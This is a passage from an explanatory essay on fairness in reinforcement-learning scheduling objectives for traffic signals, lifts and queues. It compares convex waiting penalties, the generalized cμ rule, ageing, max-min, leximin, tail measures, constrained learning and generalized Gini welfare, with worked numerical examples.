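Another common way to discourage long waits is to count the people who wait longer than some limit, such as 60 seconds. This penalty is not convex, because each person adds 0 up to 60 seconds and 1 after that, however much longer they wait. Once someone has passed the limit, the penalty gives the agent no reason to serve them.

For example, suppose one passenger has waited 50 seconds for a lift and another has waited 300. The lift can collect one of them now and the other 20 seconds later.

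| Collected first | Final waits (seconds) | Number over 60 seconds | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger who has waited 50 seconds | 50 and 320 | 1 | 104,900 |
| The passenger who has waited 300 seconds | 70 and 300 | 2 | 94,900 |

An agent penalised for the number of waits over 60 seconds collects the first passenger first, because the second is late either way. If new passengers keep approaching the limit, the agent can keep putting them ahead of the second passenger indefinitely. An agent penalised for squared waits collects the second passenger first.

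Penalizing each second beyond 60 equally would keep the penalty rising as a wait got longer, but two waits of 80 seconds would receive the same total penalty as one of 60 and one of 100. Squaring the time beyond the limit gives 400 + 400 = 800 for the first pair and 1,600 for the second, so the agent would again have a reason to avoid the 100-second wait.

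## How can a penalty on the whole wait be charged step by step?

A squared penalty applies to a person's whole wait, and charging all of it when the wait ends would bring back the credit assignment problem. Designers can avoid this by charging part of the penalty at each step.

### Splitting the penalty into instalments

Let f(w) be the penalty for a wait of w steps, with f(0) = 0. When someone reaches age d, the agent pays the amount that this step adds to the penalty, f(d) − f(d−1). Over the whole wait, the agent pays

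[f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(w) − f(w−1)] = f(w),

because everything except f(w) and f(0) cancels. This works for any f. If f(w) = w, every instalment is 1, which gives the ordinary queue-length penalty. If f(w) = w², the instalment at age d is d² − (d−1)² = 2d − 1, so the agent pays 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. For the three cars, this gives:

| Step | Car A | Car B | Car C | Per-step cost |
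|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 1 | 21 |

The bottom row contains the squares of the three waits. One car is waiting at step 2 and one at step 5, so a queue-length penalty is the same at both. Here the penalty at step 2 is three times as large, because car A has been waiting longer.

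A penalty on the whole wait is strictly convex when the instalments charged at each step grow with age. As long as nothing is discounted, a convex penalty is therefore equivalent to a charge at each step that rises with age. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025) state the same equivalence for continuous time in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*.

The timing of the charge still matters if an episode ends while people are waiting. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) compares charging a dollar per unit of time in the system all on arrival, all on departure, or continuously. Charging on departure gives the lowest total, because it leaves out everyone still there at the end, and charging on arrival gives the highest. Van Mieghem proves that the three averages converge over a long enough period near full capacity, but this isn't guaranteed in a short training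 episode. Only continuous charging both works without knowing the future and counts people who are still waiting.

Raeis and Leon-Garcia use these instalments for their penalty of w + αw². At age d, a car costs

(d + αd²) − ((d−1) + α(d−1)²) = 1 + α(2d − 1).

The first w odd numbers add up to w², so the total penalty for a wait of w steps is w + αw². At α = 2, a car's first step of waiting adds 3 to the penalty and its tenth adds 39.

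Adding up this cost over all waiting cars gives (1 − α)q + 2αD, where q is the number of cars and D is the sum of their ages, so the controller doesn't need to track each car's age separately. It can estimate D from queue lengths, because each car behind a red light ages by one step at a time and D therefore grows by the length of the queue at every step. Raeis and Leon-Garcia give an algorithm for this, but it resets the estimate to zero whenever the light changes, so a car that fails to get through on green loses its accumulated age. Steeper penalties need more information; for cubed waits, the controller would also need the sum of the squared ages.

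### When does the side-road car get its green light?

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the agent never serves the side-road car, because postponing the main road's 20-second stop by one second saves 1.83 units and adds only one unit for the waiting car.

With an age-escalating cost, the saving stays the same while the price of postponement rises. Let K be the discounted cost of stopping the main road. The agent serves the car as soon as

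1 + α(2d − 1) ≥ (1 − γ)K.

K also has to include the squared part of the penalty on main-road drivers' waits. After k seconds, the k cars queueing there have waited from 1 to k seconds, so they add k + αk² to the penalty in that second. Over the 20 seconds, the discounted total is about 183 + 2,461α.

| α (waits in seconds) | Cost of stopping the main road, K | Side-road car's age when the agent serves it |
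|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | Never |
| 0.001 | 186 | 430 seconds |
| 0.01 | 208 | 55 seconds |
| 0.1 | 429 | 17 seconds |
| 1 | 2,645 | 14 seconds |

Even a tiny α ends the starvation, because the car's penalty per second rises without limit and eventually passes any fixed threshold. But at α = 0.001, the driver still waits more than seven minutes. If the main-road queue takes another 20 seconds to clear after its light turns green, the waits become about 137 seconds at α = 0.01 and 19 minutes at α = 0.001.

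Increasing α beyond 0.1 makes little difference. The squared part also protects the main-road drivers, so K grows almost in proportion to α, and the side-road driver's wait never falls below 13 seconds.

Convexity alone would not guarantee that the driver's wait ends. Suppose the penalty added each second started at 1 and rose towards 1.5 without reaching it. The total penalty would be strictly convex and satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, but the amount added each second would never reach the 1.83 units that the agent saves by postponing. To rule out starvation in every such case, that amount has to grow without bound.

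### What do common traffic rewards add up to?

Some designers use a per-step reward that penalises the accumulated waits of all the cars present. A car that waits w steps then adds 1 to the penalty at its first step, 2 at its second and w at its last, for a total of w(w+1)/2. This is half of Raeis and Leon-Garcia's penalty at α = 1, which is w + w². A designer who chose this reward simply to measure total waiting would have penalised squared waits without meaning to.

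| What the agent pays at each step | Total for a wait of w | Two waits of 5 | One wait of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people waiting | w | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of their ages | w(w+1)/2 | 30 | 55 |
| Sum of their squared ages | w(w+1)(2w+1)/6 | 110 | 385 |
| Change in the sum of their ages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row corresponds to Crites and Barto's lift penalty, which grows with the cube of the wait.

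These totals assume no discounting. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also leave it out when they derive w + αw², although their agents maximise a discounted return. At γ = 0.9, the instalments for a squared wait, discounted back to the person's arrival, are 1, 2.7, 4.05 and so on. They peak at 7.36 at the tenth step and then shrink. In general, instalments that grow in proportion to age are largest after discounting at an age of about 1/(1 − γ). An endless wait therefore has a finite total penalty even when the penalty is squared, 190 units at γ = 0.9, compared with 10 under the linear sum.

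Squaring can still reverse the choices that discounting distorts. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.9 sent a taxi, leaving one person to wait ten steps, instead of a shuttle, which would have left two people to wait five steps each. With squared waits, the discounted penalty is 54.0 for the taxi and 37.5 for the shuttle, so the agent sends the shuttle. The side-road driver also still gets a green light. At every second, the agent compares that second's penalty with the reduction in penalty from postponing the green light. The driver's wait so far affects this comparison only by raising that second's penalty.

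### Rewarding a fall in waiting time

The last row of the table describes a popular reward that penalises the agent when the accumulated waits rise and rewards it when they fall, instead of penalising the accumulated waits themselves. This seems natural because the agent learns at once whether its last action helped.

A waiting car adds 1 to the sum of ages at each step. When it leaves, its whole age is subtracted from the sum, which cancels the penalties it added. Car A's penalties total 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, and those of a car that waited an hour would also total zero. Without discounting, the total for an episode that starts with an empty junction is the accumulated waits of the cars still there at the end, so every policy that empties the junction by then scores the same.

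Discounting restores a penalty, because the refund arrives later than the charges. Measured from the car's arrival, a wait of w costs

(1 + γ + … + γʷ⁻¹) − wγʷ = (1 − γ)(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + wγʷ⁻¹).

The second bracket on the right is the discounted sum of charges for the car's age at every step. So in a long run, rewarding the change and charging for the accumulated waits lead to the same best policy. At γ = 0.99, though, rewarding the change makes the net penalty a hundredth as large, while the individual rewards remain big. An agent may find it hard to learn from large charges and refunds that almost cancel. The value of each further step, (1 − γ)dγᵈ⁻¹, again peaks near an age of 1/(1 − γ) and then falls.

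*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* tests three such difference rewards. The table shows average waits in seconds for the best of ten training runs with each reward. Medium demand is close to the junction's capacity, and high demand slightly exceeds it.

| Reward based on | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
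| Change in queue length | 6.47 | 8.96 | 18.87 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Lost time | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Change in lost time | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |

Lost time also counts the delay to slow-moving cars. The changes in stopped time and lost time were among the worst rewards in the comparison, although seven earlier studies had used such rewards.

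The cancellation may have contributed, but these results don't show that it was the cause. The change in queue length cancels in the same way, yet it did about as well as queue length itself except at high demand. The agents also used a discount factor of 0.8 per decision, which leaves a fifth of the penalty in place. The lost-time reward compares the delay in the latest interval with the delay in the one before, so it never includes a car's whole wait. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that delay and stopped time contain information about earlier moments, whereas queue length and speed describe only the present.

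Usaid, Silaych and colleagues (2026) still use this reward in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control*. The basic reward for their proposed controller, which covers several junctions, is the fall in the accumulated waits of the cars present. They add a penalty for expected congestion on the roads ahead and another for uneven queues, which they describe as a fairness term. Their discount factor is below 1, so the basic reward does not vanish, but the closer they set it to 1, the more the two penalties will dominate. They have not yet trained the controller, so its effect on waits is unknown.

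### The generalized cμ rule

Once the cost of waiting rises with age, the best order of service depends on how long people have waited. The cμ rule for linear costs ignores this, because c, the cost of delaying a job for a minute, is fixed. Van Mieghem's generalized cμ rule replaces the fixed c with the current cost per minute of the oldest job in the class. If that job has age a, the class has priority

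μ × c(a),

where μ is again the service rate and c(a) is the slope of the penalty at a. The server takes the oldest job from the class with the highest value.

The formula comes from looking only a moment ahead. If the server works on a job for a short time δ, it finishes the job with a probability of about μδ. Finishing it avoids a penalty of roughly c(a)δ for keeping the job another moment. The expected saving is μc(a)δ², which is largest for the job with the highest μc(a).

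Serving the oldest job in each class is also the right choice when the penalty is convex and the server cannot tell which jobs in the class are shorter. Van Mieghem proves this by swapping two jobs, much as in the earlier comparison of first-come-first-served with overtaking.

Suppose some jobs take one minute and others ten, and the penalty for each is w + 0.1w², where w is its wait in minutes. At age a, a job's penalty grows by 1 + 0.2a per minute. Dividing this rate by the job's length gives a priority of 1 for a one-minute job that has just arrived and (1 + 0.2a)/10 for a ten-minute job. The long job therefore goes ahead of new short ones after 45 minutes, whereas under the linear sum it never would.

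Van Mieghem proves that the total penalty under his rule comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible in heavy traffic, when the workload approaches the server's capacity. Near capacity, the total amount of unfinished work changes slowly compared with how fast the server can shrink one queue and let another grow. At each moment, the server therefore has a roughly fixed amount of waiting work to divide among the classes. The total penalty is lowest when μc(a) is equal for every class, because otherwise the server could reduce the penalty by shifting some of the waiting work from a class with a high value to one with a low value. Always serving the class with the highest value keeps the values close together.

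Budhiraja and colleagues found that with linear costs, the best division puts all the waiting in the class with the lowest cμ. With convex costs, every class usually bears some of the waiting, though not necessarily in equal shares. If the penalty is w² for both one-minute and ten-minute jobs, μc(a) is equal across the two classes when jobs wait in proportion to their length, so the long jobs wait ten times as long as the short ones.

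The proof holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, including patterns that change over time, and it extends to several identical servers. The rule needs only service rates and ages. It does not apply directly to a traffic light, because a light loses time whenever it switches. In the side-road example, that lost time is the only reason to make the driver wait.

### Acting before the cost rises

Van Mieghem leaves open how well his rule works when the server has plenty of spare capacity. Li and colleagues give an example where it does badly. Some jobs incur no penalty until a deadline and a large one afterwards, while others incur a small, constant penalty. The jobs with deadlines have zero priority until the deadline passes, so the server turns to them only once they are late.

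Their alternative replaces the current cost c(a) with the expected cost at a later age, a + X, where X is exponentially distributed with mean 1/(μ − λ). Here λ is the arrival rate of jobs in the same class. X is larger on average when the class is busier, because a job that joins a long queue of urgent jobs will not finish soon.

*LookAhead* (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about this formula for a simple case. A single server can interrupt its work, jobs arrive at random, and their lengths are exponentially distributed. One class of jobs has a cost that rises with age, and the other has a constant cost. The paper considers policies that base a job's priority only on its class and age, and never lower it as the job gets older. The best of these policies makes jobs with the rising cost wait behind the others until they reach a certain age, then puts them in front. It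 is not known how much further a more complicated policy could reduce the cost.

For example, suppose that jobs in both classes take one minute on average and that jobs in the first class arrive once every two minutes. Jobs in the second class incur a penalty of 1 per minute. Jobs in the first incur no penalty for ten minutes and 5 per minute after that. Under the generalized cμ rule, jobs in the first class move ahead of those in the second at ten minutes. Under the new rule, they move ahead when 5 times the probability of still being there at the ten-minute deadline equals 1, which happens after about 6.8 minutes. The mean of X here is two minutes, the average time a job remains once it competes only with others in its class.

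Looking ahead matters much less for squared waits. The penalty per minute then grows linearly with the wait, so the new rule just adds 1/(μ − λ) to every job's age. Li and colleagues simulated two classes of jobs, one whose penalty per minute rose linearly and one whose penalty per minute rose quadratically. The new rule did only negligibly better than the generalized cμ rule, and both did much better than first-come-first-served.

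Looking ahead can even make the schedule worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, two classes have the same service rate and the same squared penalty but different arrival rates. First-come-first-served is best here, and the generalized cμ rule reproduces it, but the new rule favours the busier class. With a service rate of one job a minute and arrival rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the new rule adds 2.5 minutes to the age of jobs in the busier class and 1.25 to the others. A job in the busier class that has waited three minutes therefore goes ahead of a job in the other class that has waited four.

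### Raising priority instead of cost

An older way to help people who have waited a long time is to raise their priority directly. Operating systems do this to stop a low-priority program from waiting forever, and programmers call it ageing. In the 1960s, Leonard Kleinrock analysed a queueing version in which each job starts with a priority of zero and gains priority at a constant rate that depends on its class. A job in a class that gains priority slowly will still outrank a new job in a faster class once it has waited long enough.

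Unlike a cost that rises with a job's age, ageing changes the order of service rather than the objective. Gurushankar and colleagues point out that jobs in these priority models have no waiting cost, and that researchers use the models to calculate how long jobs take rather than to find the order that minimizes cost. Whoever sets the ageing rates has to decide how much faster one class should gain priority than another, whereas the generalized cμ rule derives this from the penalty and the service rates.

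The two approaches give the same order when the penalties are quadratic. If a class has a penalty of bw², the penalty grows by 2ba per minute at age a, so the class's priority under the generalized cμ rule is 2bμa. This rises from zero at a constant rate, as in Kleinrock's model. The orders can differ for other penalties. Two jobs that arrive together never change places under constant rates, but a job with a deadline may start behind another and need to pass it as the deadline approaches. Li and colleagues also tested a policy based on accumulated priority. They found that its total waiting penalty was never lower than that of their own policy and was often much higher, though it is not designed to minimise that total.

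Ageing needs no training, and an engineer can add it to an existing scheduler, as Sundaresan did with his time limit for language-model requests. But if the designer still judges the scheduler by the linear sum, ageing will often appear to make it worse, because taking a long job early delays several short ones. A linear penalty would also give a learning agent no incentive to protect long-waiting jobs in decisions that the ageing rule did not control.

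### Why the agent needs to know ages

Under a convex penalty, unlike a linear one, the penalty for each further second depends on how long the side-road driver has already waited. The agent should therefore treat a car that has waited five seconds differently from one that has waited five minutes, which it can do only if its state distinguishes the two.

Suppose the agent knows that a car is on the side road but not how long it has been there. It has to treat every second alike, so unless it acts at random, it either serves the car immediately or never does. At α = 0.01, the total penalty, measured from the car's arrival, is 208 if the agent serves the car immediately and 299 if it never does, so it does best to stop the main road at once for every car. If it knew how long the car had been waiting, it could serve it at 55 seconds, for a total of 183. At α = 0.001, the total is 186 for serving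 the car immediately and 120 for never serving it, so the driver is stuck again even though the penalty is convex. It is harder to predict what a learning agent would do in practice, because its training would mix penalties from cars that had just arrived and cars that had waited a long time, which would look identical to it.

The agent in Raeis and Leon-Garcia's experiment observes the queue length and the sum of ages on each road. These quantities determine the current penalty but not always the future one. Two cars with ages of 30 seconds each have the same sum as two with ages of 5 and 55. If only the first car in the lane gets through, the remaining car's age is 30 seconds in the first case and 5 in the second.

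Tracking the age of every job would solve this, but the list grows with the queue. Li and colleagues show that the age of the oldest job in each class is enough for their purposes, provided the server takes jobs within a class in order of arrival and new ones arrive at random at a known average rate. Every job in the class that arrived after the oldest one is then still in the queue, so the rate determines how many there are likely to be and how long they have probably waited.

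A lift controller can use the call button to measure only the first passenger's wait at each floor. If that passenger pressed it 60 seconds ago and passengers arrive every 30 seconds on average, about two more people are probably waiting, and their average wait so far is 30 seconds. The square of the first passenger's wait is 3,600. Each of the others adds an expected 1,200, because an arrival time spread evenly over 60 seconds gives an average squared wait of 60²/3. The expected total is 6,000, so a controller that counted only the first passenger would miss 40% of it.

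A camera provides less information than the button does. Usaid and colleagues' controller would receive maps of how many vehicles are on each road, which show where cars are but not when they stopped. It would also receive some earlier maps and keep a memory of past observations. From these, it might learn to estimate how long a queue has been standing, but it could not easily tell whether the car at the front had been there the whole time.

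## What happens if only the longest wait counts?

An agent that minimises squared waits may still make one driver wait more than two hours longer to save a million others one second each, but one that minimises only the longest wait would never do so. This objective is called max-min because, for a good such as income, it means maximising the smallest share. Waiting is bad, so here it means minimising the longest wait.

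The three plans for four people have longest waits of 6, 10 and 20 minutes. A max-min agent chooses the even plan, although its total of 24 minutes is the highest of the three.

If only the longest wait counts, the agent also lets the side-road car go. Stopping the main road makes its first driver wait 20 seconds, so the longest wait is 20 seconds if the side-road car goes within 20 seconds of arriving. After that, every second the side-road car waits raises the longest wait. The side-road driver therefore gets a green light within 20 seconds, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight such as α.

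### Raising the power

Max-min is the limit of penalties that raise each wait to a higher and higher power p. Taking the pth root of the sum makes different powers comparable:

(w₁ᵖ + w₂ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ)^(1/p).

If the longest wait is M, the sum inside the brackets is at least Mᵖ and at most nMᵖ, so its pth root lies between M and n^(1/p) × M. As p grows, n^(1/p) approaches 1, so the root approaches M.

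| Plan | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 10 | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 24.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Mixed | 22.0 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Concentrated | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |

Squaring is enough to produce the max-min ranking for these plans, but larger groups require higher powers. Suppose a thousand people could each wait nine minutes, or one of them could wait ten while the rest don't wait at all. Max-min ranks the first plan higher, but a power penalty does so only if 1,000 × 9ᵖ is less than 10ᵖ, which takes a power of at least 66. A large enough group would reverse the ranking at any given power.

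### Breaking ties with leximin

Max-min counts only the longest wait. It ranks (20, 20, 20, 20) and (0, 0, 0, 20) as equal, although three people are much better off in the second case. Like the linear sum, it also fails the strict Pigou-Dalton principle. Changing waits of (2, 8, 10) to (5, 5, 10) narrows a gap without changing the total, but max-min doesn't rank this as an improvement because the longest wait is still ten minutes.

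Leximin fixes both problems. It compares the longest waits first, then the second longest if the longest are equal, and so on. It prefers (0, 0, 0, 20) to (20, 20, 20, 20), and (5, 5, 10) to (2, 8, 10). It ranks the three plans as max-min does, because no two of them have the same longest wait.

Leximin is difficult to turn into a reward because an arbitrarily small change in waits can reverse its rankings. It ranks (0, 10) above (10, 10), but if both waits in the second pair fall below ten, even to 9.99, it ranks that pair higher. If waits are whole numbers of steps, penalizing each of n people by (n + 1)ʷ for a wait of w steps does reproduce leximin, because one person's wait of w + 1 steps is then penalized more than n waits of w steps combined. With a thousand people and waits of up to 100 steps, however, the largest penalty has 301 digits, which is far too large for the 32-bit numbers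 that neural networks commonly use.

### Rawls and shared data links

Writers on fairness often trace max-min to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest delay at traffic lights as its "Rawlsian" measure. It describes the principle as improving the worst case as much as possible without necessarily rejecting disparities.

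Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society and how people's lives go under them, not about queues. The driver who waits longest this morning may be well off in every other respect and may have the shortest wait tomorrow. Rawls's argument therefore does not show that a traffic light should minimise the longest wait.

Network engineers use max-min to divide the capacity of data links, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Robert Gallager describe the method in their textbook *Data Networks*. Suppose that one link carries 10 megabits per second and another carries 4. User A needs the first link, user C needs the second, and user B needs both. A procedure called water-filling raises everyone's rate together until a link is full, fixes the rates of the users on that link, and continues with the others:

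1. When all three users reach 2 megabits per second, the second link is full, so B and C stay at 2.
2. A's rate continues to rise until the first link is full, at 8.

The rates are then 8, 2 and 2, for a total of 12. Raising B's rate would mean taking capacity from C, who has no more than B. Maximising the total instead would give A 10, C 4 and B nothing, for a total of 14, because every megabit for B uses capacity that both A and C could have used. Water-filling does more than plain max-min requires. Stopping after the first stage would also leave the smallest rate at 2, but A would get none of the spare capacity.

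### Charging for the longest wait

Riehl and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning method for traffic lights that Li, Ma and colleagues developed in 2020. Li, Ma and colleagues aimed for fairness rather than efficiency, and measured fairness by the longest delay of any vehicle.

The longest wait is a property of a whole episode, so charging for it step by step requires a way to divide it up. One option is to keep a record of the greatest age that any car has reached and to charge one unit whenever a car breaks that record. Another is to charge for the age of the oldest car present at each step. For the three cars A, B and C, these give:

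| Step | Oldest car's age | Record so far | Charge for breaking the record | Charge for the oldest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 11 |

The record charges add up to 4, which is car A's wait, the longest of the three. The agent needs access to the current record, because another step for a car of age 3 adds a charge of one unit if the record is 3 and no charge if it is 4. The oldest-age charges add up to a different quantity, in which a car waiting alone counts as much as it would in the sum of all ages, and a car waiting alongside an older one counts for nothing.

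Penalizing only new record waits gives the agent little to learn from. In an episode with a thousand drivers, one driver's wait determines the whole penalty, and shortening the other 999 waits doesn't reduce it. Once someone has waited ten minutes, later drivers can wait up to ten minutes without adding to the penalty, so the agent would have no reason to serve the side-road car within 20 seconds.

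### What max-min leaves out

Suppose one driver waits 600 seconds and a thousand others go straight through. A max-min agent would rather have all 1,001 drivers wait 599 seconds. This adds about 166 hours of waiting to save one driver one second. The linear sum allowed small savings for many people to justify any delay for one person, while max-min allows a small saving for the person who waits longest to justify delays for any number of others. Leximin has the same problem, because the other waits matter only when the longest ones are equal.

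Such extreme choices arise only at a busy junction. *Fair, Real-Time Control of a Traffic Signal* compares several controllers, including one that minimises the longest delay and one that minimises the average delay. In light to moderate traffic, the controllers that respond in real time perform similarly, and all do much better than a fixed timetable because they don't hold cars at a red light while nobody is crossing.

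Max-min has a different problem when the controller cannot serve someone. If a car breaks down at the start of an hour-long episode and the detector keeps counting it, the longest wait is 3,600 seconds under every plan. Max-min then ranks all plans as equal, whether the other drivers wait one minute or 50. Leximin can still break the tie by comparing the second-longest waits.

### How noisy is the maximum?

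The longest wait also varies a lot by chance. Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, using traffic data from a weekday afternoon peak. They compared a controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS, two widely used systems that adjust signals to detected traffic, with two modified versions. The first gives the busiest direction less extra green time when cars on conflicting roads have waited a long time. The second can shorten a green light when a car has just arrived at a red one and faces a long wait, and it returns the lost time in the next cycle. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

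| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 127 (21) | 878 (323) |
| Accounts for waits on conflicting roads | 114 (17) | 852 (268) |
| Can shorten green lights | 129 (16) | 808 (184) |
| Max-pressure | 145 (11) | 1,247 (572) |
| Fixed timetable | 325 (25) | 2,677 (710) |

Under max-pressure, the standard deviation is 7% of the average delay but 46% of the longest delay. The fixed timetable is clearly worst on both measures, but smaller differences are hard to establish. The longest delay was 70 seconds shorter in the version that can shorten green lights, but if the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 83 seconds, so it could easily be due to chance. The same paper's breakdown by starting road also gives longest delays of more than 1,000 seconds for this version, which is inconsistent with the overall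 figure of 808.

The researchers tuned the controllers to minimise average delay and used the longest delay only to evaluate them. An agent trained to minimise the longest delay would have the same noise in its reward, and would need many episodes to establish whether a policy change had helped.

### Percentiles and worst-tail averages

Measures that cover more than one person are less noisy. The next table assumes a thousand independent, exponentially distributed waits with a mean of one minute. Waits in a real queue depend on each other, so actual figures would differ.

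| Measure | Expected value (minutes) | Standard deviation | As a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 95th percentile | 3.0 | 0.14 | 5% |
| Average of the longest 5% | 4.0 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Longest wait | 7.5 | 1.28 | 17% |

Increasing the number of waits to 10,000 would make the first three measures more precise, but the longest wait would be just as noisy. Its expected value would also rise to about 9.8 minutes, so a longer test can make the same controller look worse.

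Raeis and Leon-Garcia observe that there is no standard measure of fairness for individual delays, and they use the 95th percentile as one of several. But as a training objective, a percentile would give the agent an incentive to neglect the slowest drivers. Suppose 94 drivers out of 100 wait four minutes and six wait ten. Another plan makes four of those six wait an hour but cuts everyone else's wait to three minutes. The 95th percentile falls from ten minutes to three, so the agent chooses the second plan. Like a count of waits over 60 seconds, the percentile does not depend on how far the longest waits exceed it.

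The average of the longest 5% does include those waits. In this example, it rises from 10 minutes to 48.6, so the agent would choose the first plan. Finance researchers call this measure conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. Like the maximum, it weights waits by their rank, but it counts every minute within the longest 5% equally. If the five longest waits are all 20 minutes, changing them to four waits of 15 minutes and one of 40 leaves their average at 20, as long as nobody else waits more than 15 minutes.

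### Putting a limit on the longest wait

A designer can also set a hard cap on the longest wait and minimise the total among the plans that stay within it. A cap of 20 minutes allows all three plans, so the agent chooses the concentrated one. A cap of ten leaves the even and mixed plans, and the agent chooses the mixed one. A cap of six leaves only the even plan, and a cap of five rules out all three. Minnesota's four-minute limit on ramp delay applies the same principle.

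Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to several junctions at once in *Vehicle-Level Fairness-Oriented Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They argue that a controller need not pursue perfect fairness, so they constrain the longest wait on each junction's lanes and look for the most efficient policy within that constraint. In tests on two real-world scenarios and one synthetic one, they report fairer waits for individual vehicles while maintaining average efficiency.

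The method enforces the cap through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the constrained quantity. Training usually raises λ while the longest wait exceeds the cap and lowers it while the longest wait is below the cap. The agent minimises the total wait plus λ times the longest wait. This penalty is 20 + 20λ for the concentrated plan, 22 + 10λ for the mixed plan and 24 + 6λ for the even plan. The mixed plan has the lowest penalty when λ is between 0.2 and 0.5, so with a cap of ten minutes, λ should settle in that range.

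This does not always work. If the mixed plan's total were 23 minutes instead of 22, no value of λ would make it the best choice. The agent could use the concentrated plan two days a week and the even plan on the other five. The longest wait would then average exactly ten minutes, but someone would wait 20 minutes on each of those two days. If the multiplier were adjusted based on the average, this schedule would count as meeting the cap.

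*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) also uses Lagrange multipliers, but its constraints, called GreenTime, GreenSkip and PhaseSkip, penalise policies that would be unrealistic on a real road. As their names suggest, they apply to the signal's behaviour rather than to drivers' waits. A rule against repeatedly skipping a direction would protect a lone driver there even if the controller could not measure the wait.

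A cap has to be achievable. With the broken-down car, no plan can keep the longest wait below ten minutes, so λ would keep rising during training. Random variation in the longest wait would then count for more and more compared with the total, and it would become harder for the agent to learn to reduce the other drivers' waits.

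## How do rank-weighted objectives such as generalized Gini welfare work?

A linear sum weights every wait equally, and max-min gives all the weight to the longest one. Generalized Gini welfare covers the range between them. It sorts outcomes from worst to best and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-off person counts most but everyone else still counts. The economist John Weymark set out its properties in 1981, and Siddique and colleagues use it as the objective for their learning agents.

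For n people, let w₍₁₎ be the longest wait, w₍₂₎ the second longest and so on. Then

score = a₁w₍₁₎ + a₂w₍₂₎ + … + aₙw₍ₙ₎, with a₁ > a₂ > … > aₙ > 0.

If the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average in minutes. Economists usually apply the formula to goods such as income, where a higher score is better, but for waits a lower score is better.

The table applies five sets of weights to the three plans for four people. Some rows use equal or zero weights, which are limiting cases of the definition.

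| Weights, from the longest wait to the shortest | Even (6, 6, 6, 6) | Mixed (4, 4, 4, 10) | Concentrated (0, 0, 0, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 6.0 | 5.5 | **5.0** |
| 0.3, then 0.7/3 each | 6.0 | **5.8** | 6.0 |
| 7/16, 5/16, 3/16, 1/16 | **6.0** | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | **6.0** | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | **6.0** | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Equal weights give the average wait, so the agent chooses the concentrated plan, as it does under the linear sum. The last row is max-min. If the three shorter waits share the remaining weight equally, the agent chooses the mixed plan when the weight on the longest wait is between 0.286 and 0.333, and the even plan when it is higher. At 0.333, the longest wait has only 1.5 times the weight of each of the others, so a modest difference in weights is enough to equalise the waits here.

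Generalized Gini welfare is named after the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality based on the average gap between two randomly chosen incomes. With the weights in the third row, the score is the average wait plus half the average gap between two randomly chosen waits, where the same person may be chosen twice. For the mixed plan, this is 5.5 + 1.1 = 6.6 minutes.

The weights must decrease strictly for the score to satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. Changing waits of (2, 8, 10) to (5, 5, 10) lowers the score from 7.8 to 7.5 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but would leave the score unchanged if the second and third weights were equal.

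### Rank instead of length

Generalized Gini welfare weights each person's wait by its rank among all the waits, so the longest wait gets the same weight whether it is two minutes or two hours. Under a convex penalty, the importance of another minute depends instead on how long the person has already waited.

This means that a delay affecting everyone equally doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. With Gini weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the even plan scores 6 and the mixed plan 7. If everyone has to wait ten minutes longer, the scores become 16 and 17, and the agent still chooses the even plan. An agent minimising the sum of squares would switch from the even plan to the mixed one, because the delay changes the sums from 144 and 148 to 1,024 and 988.

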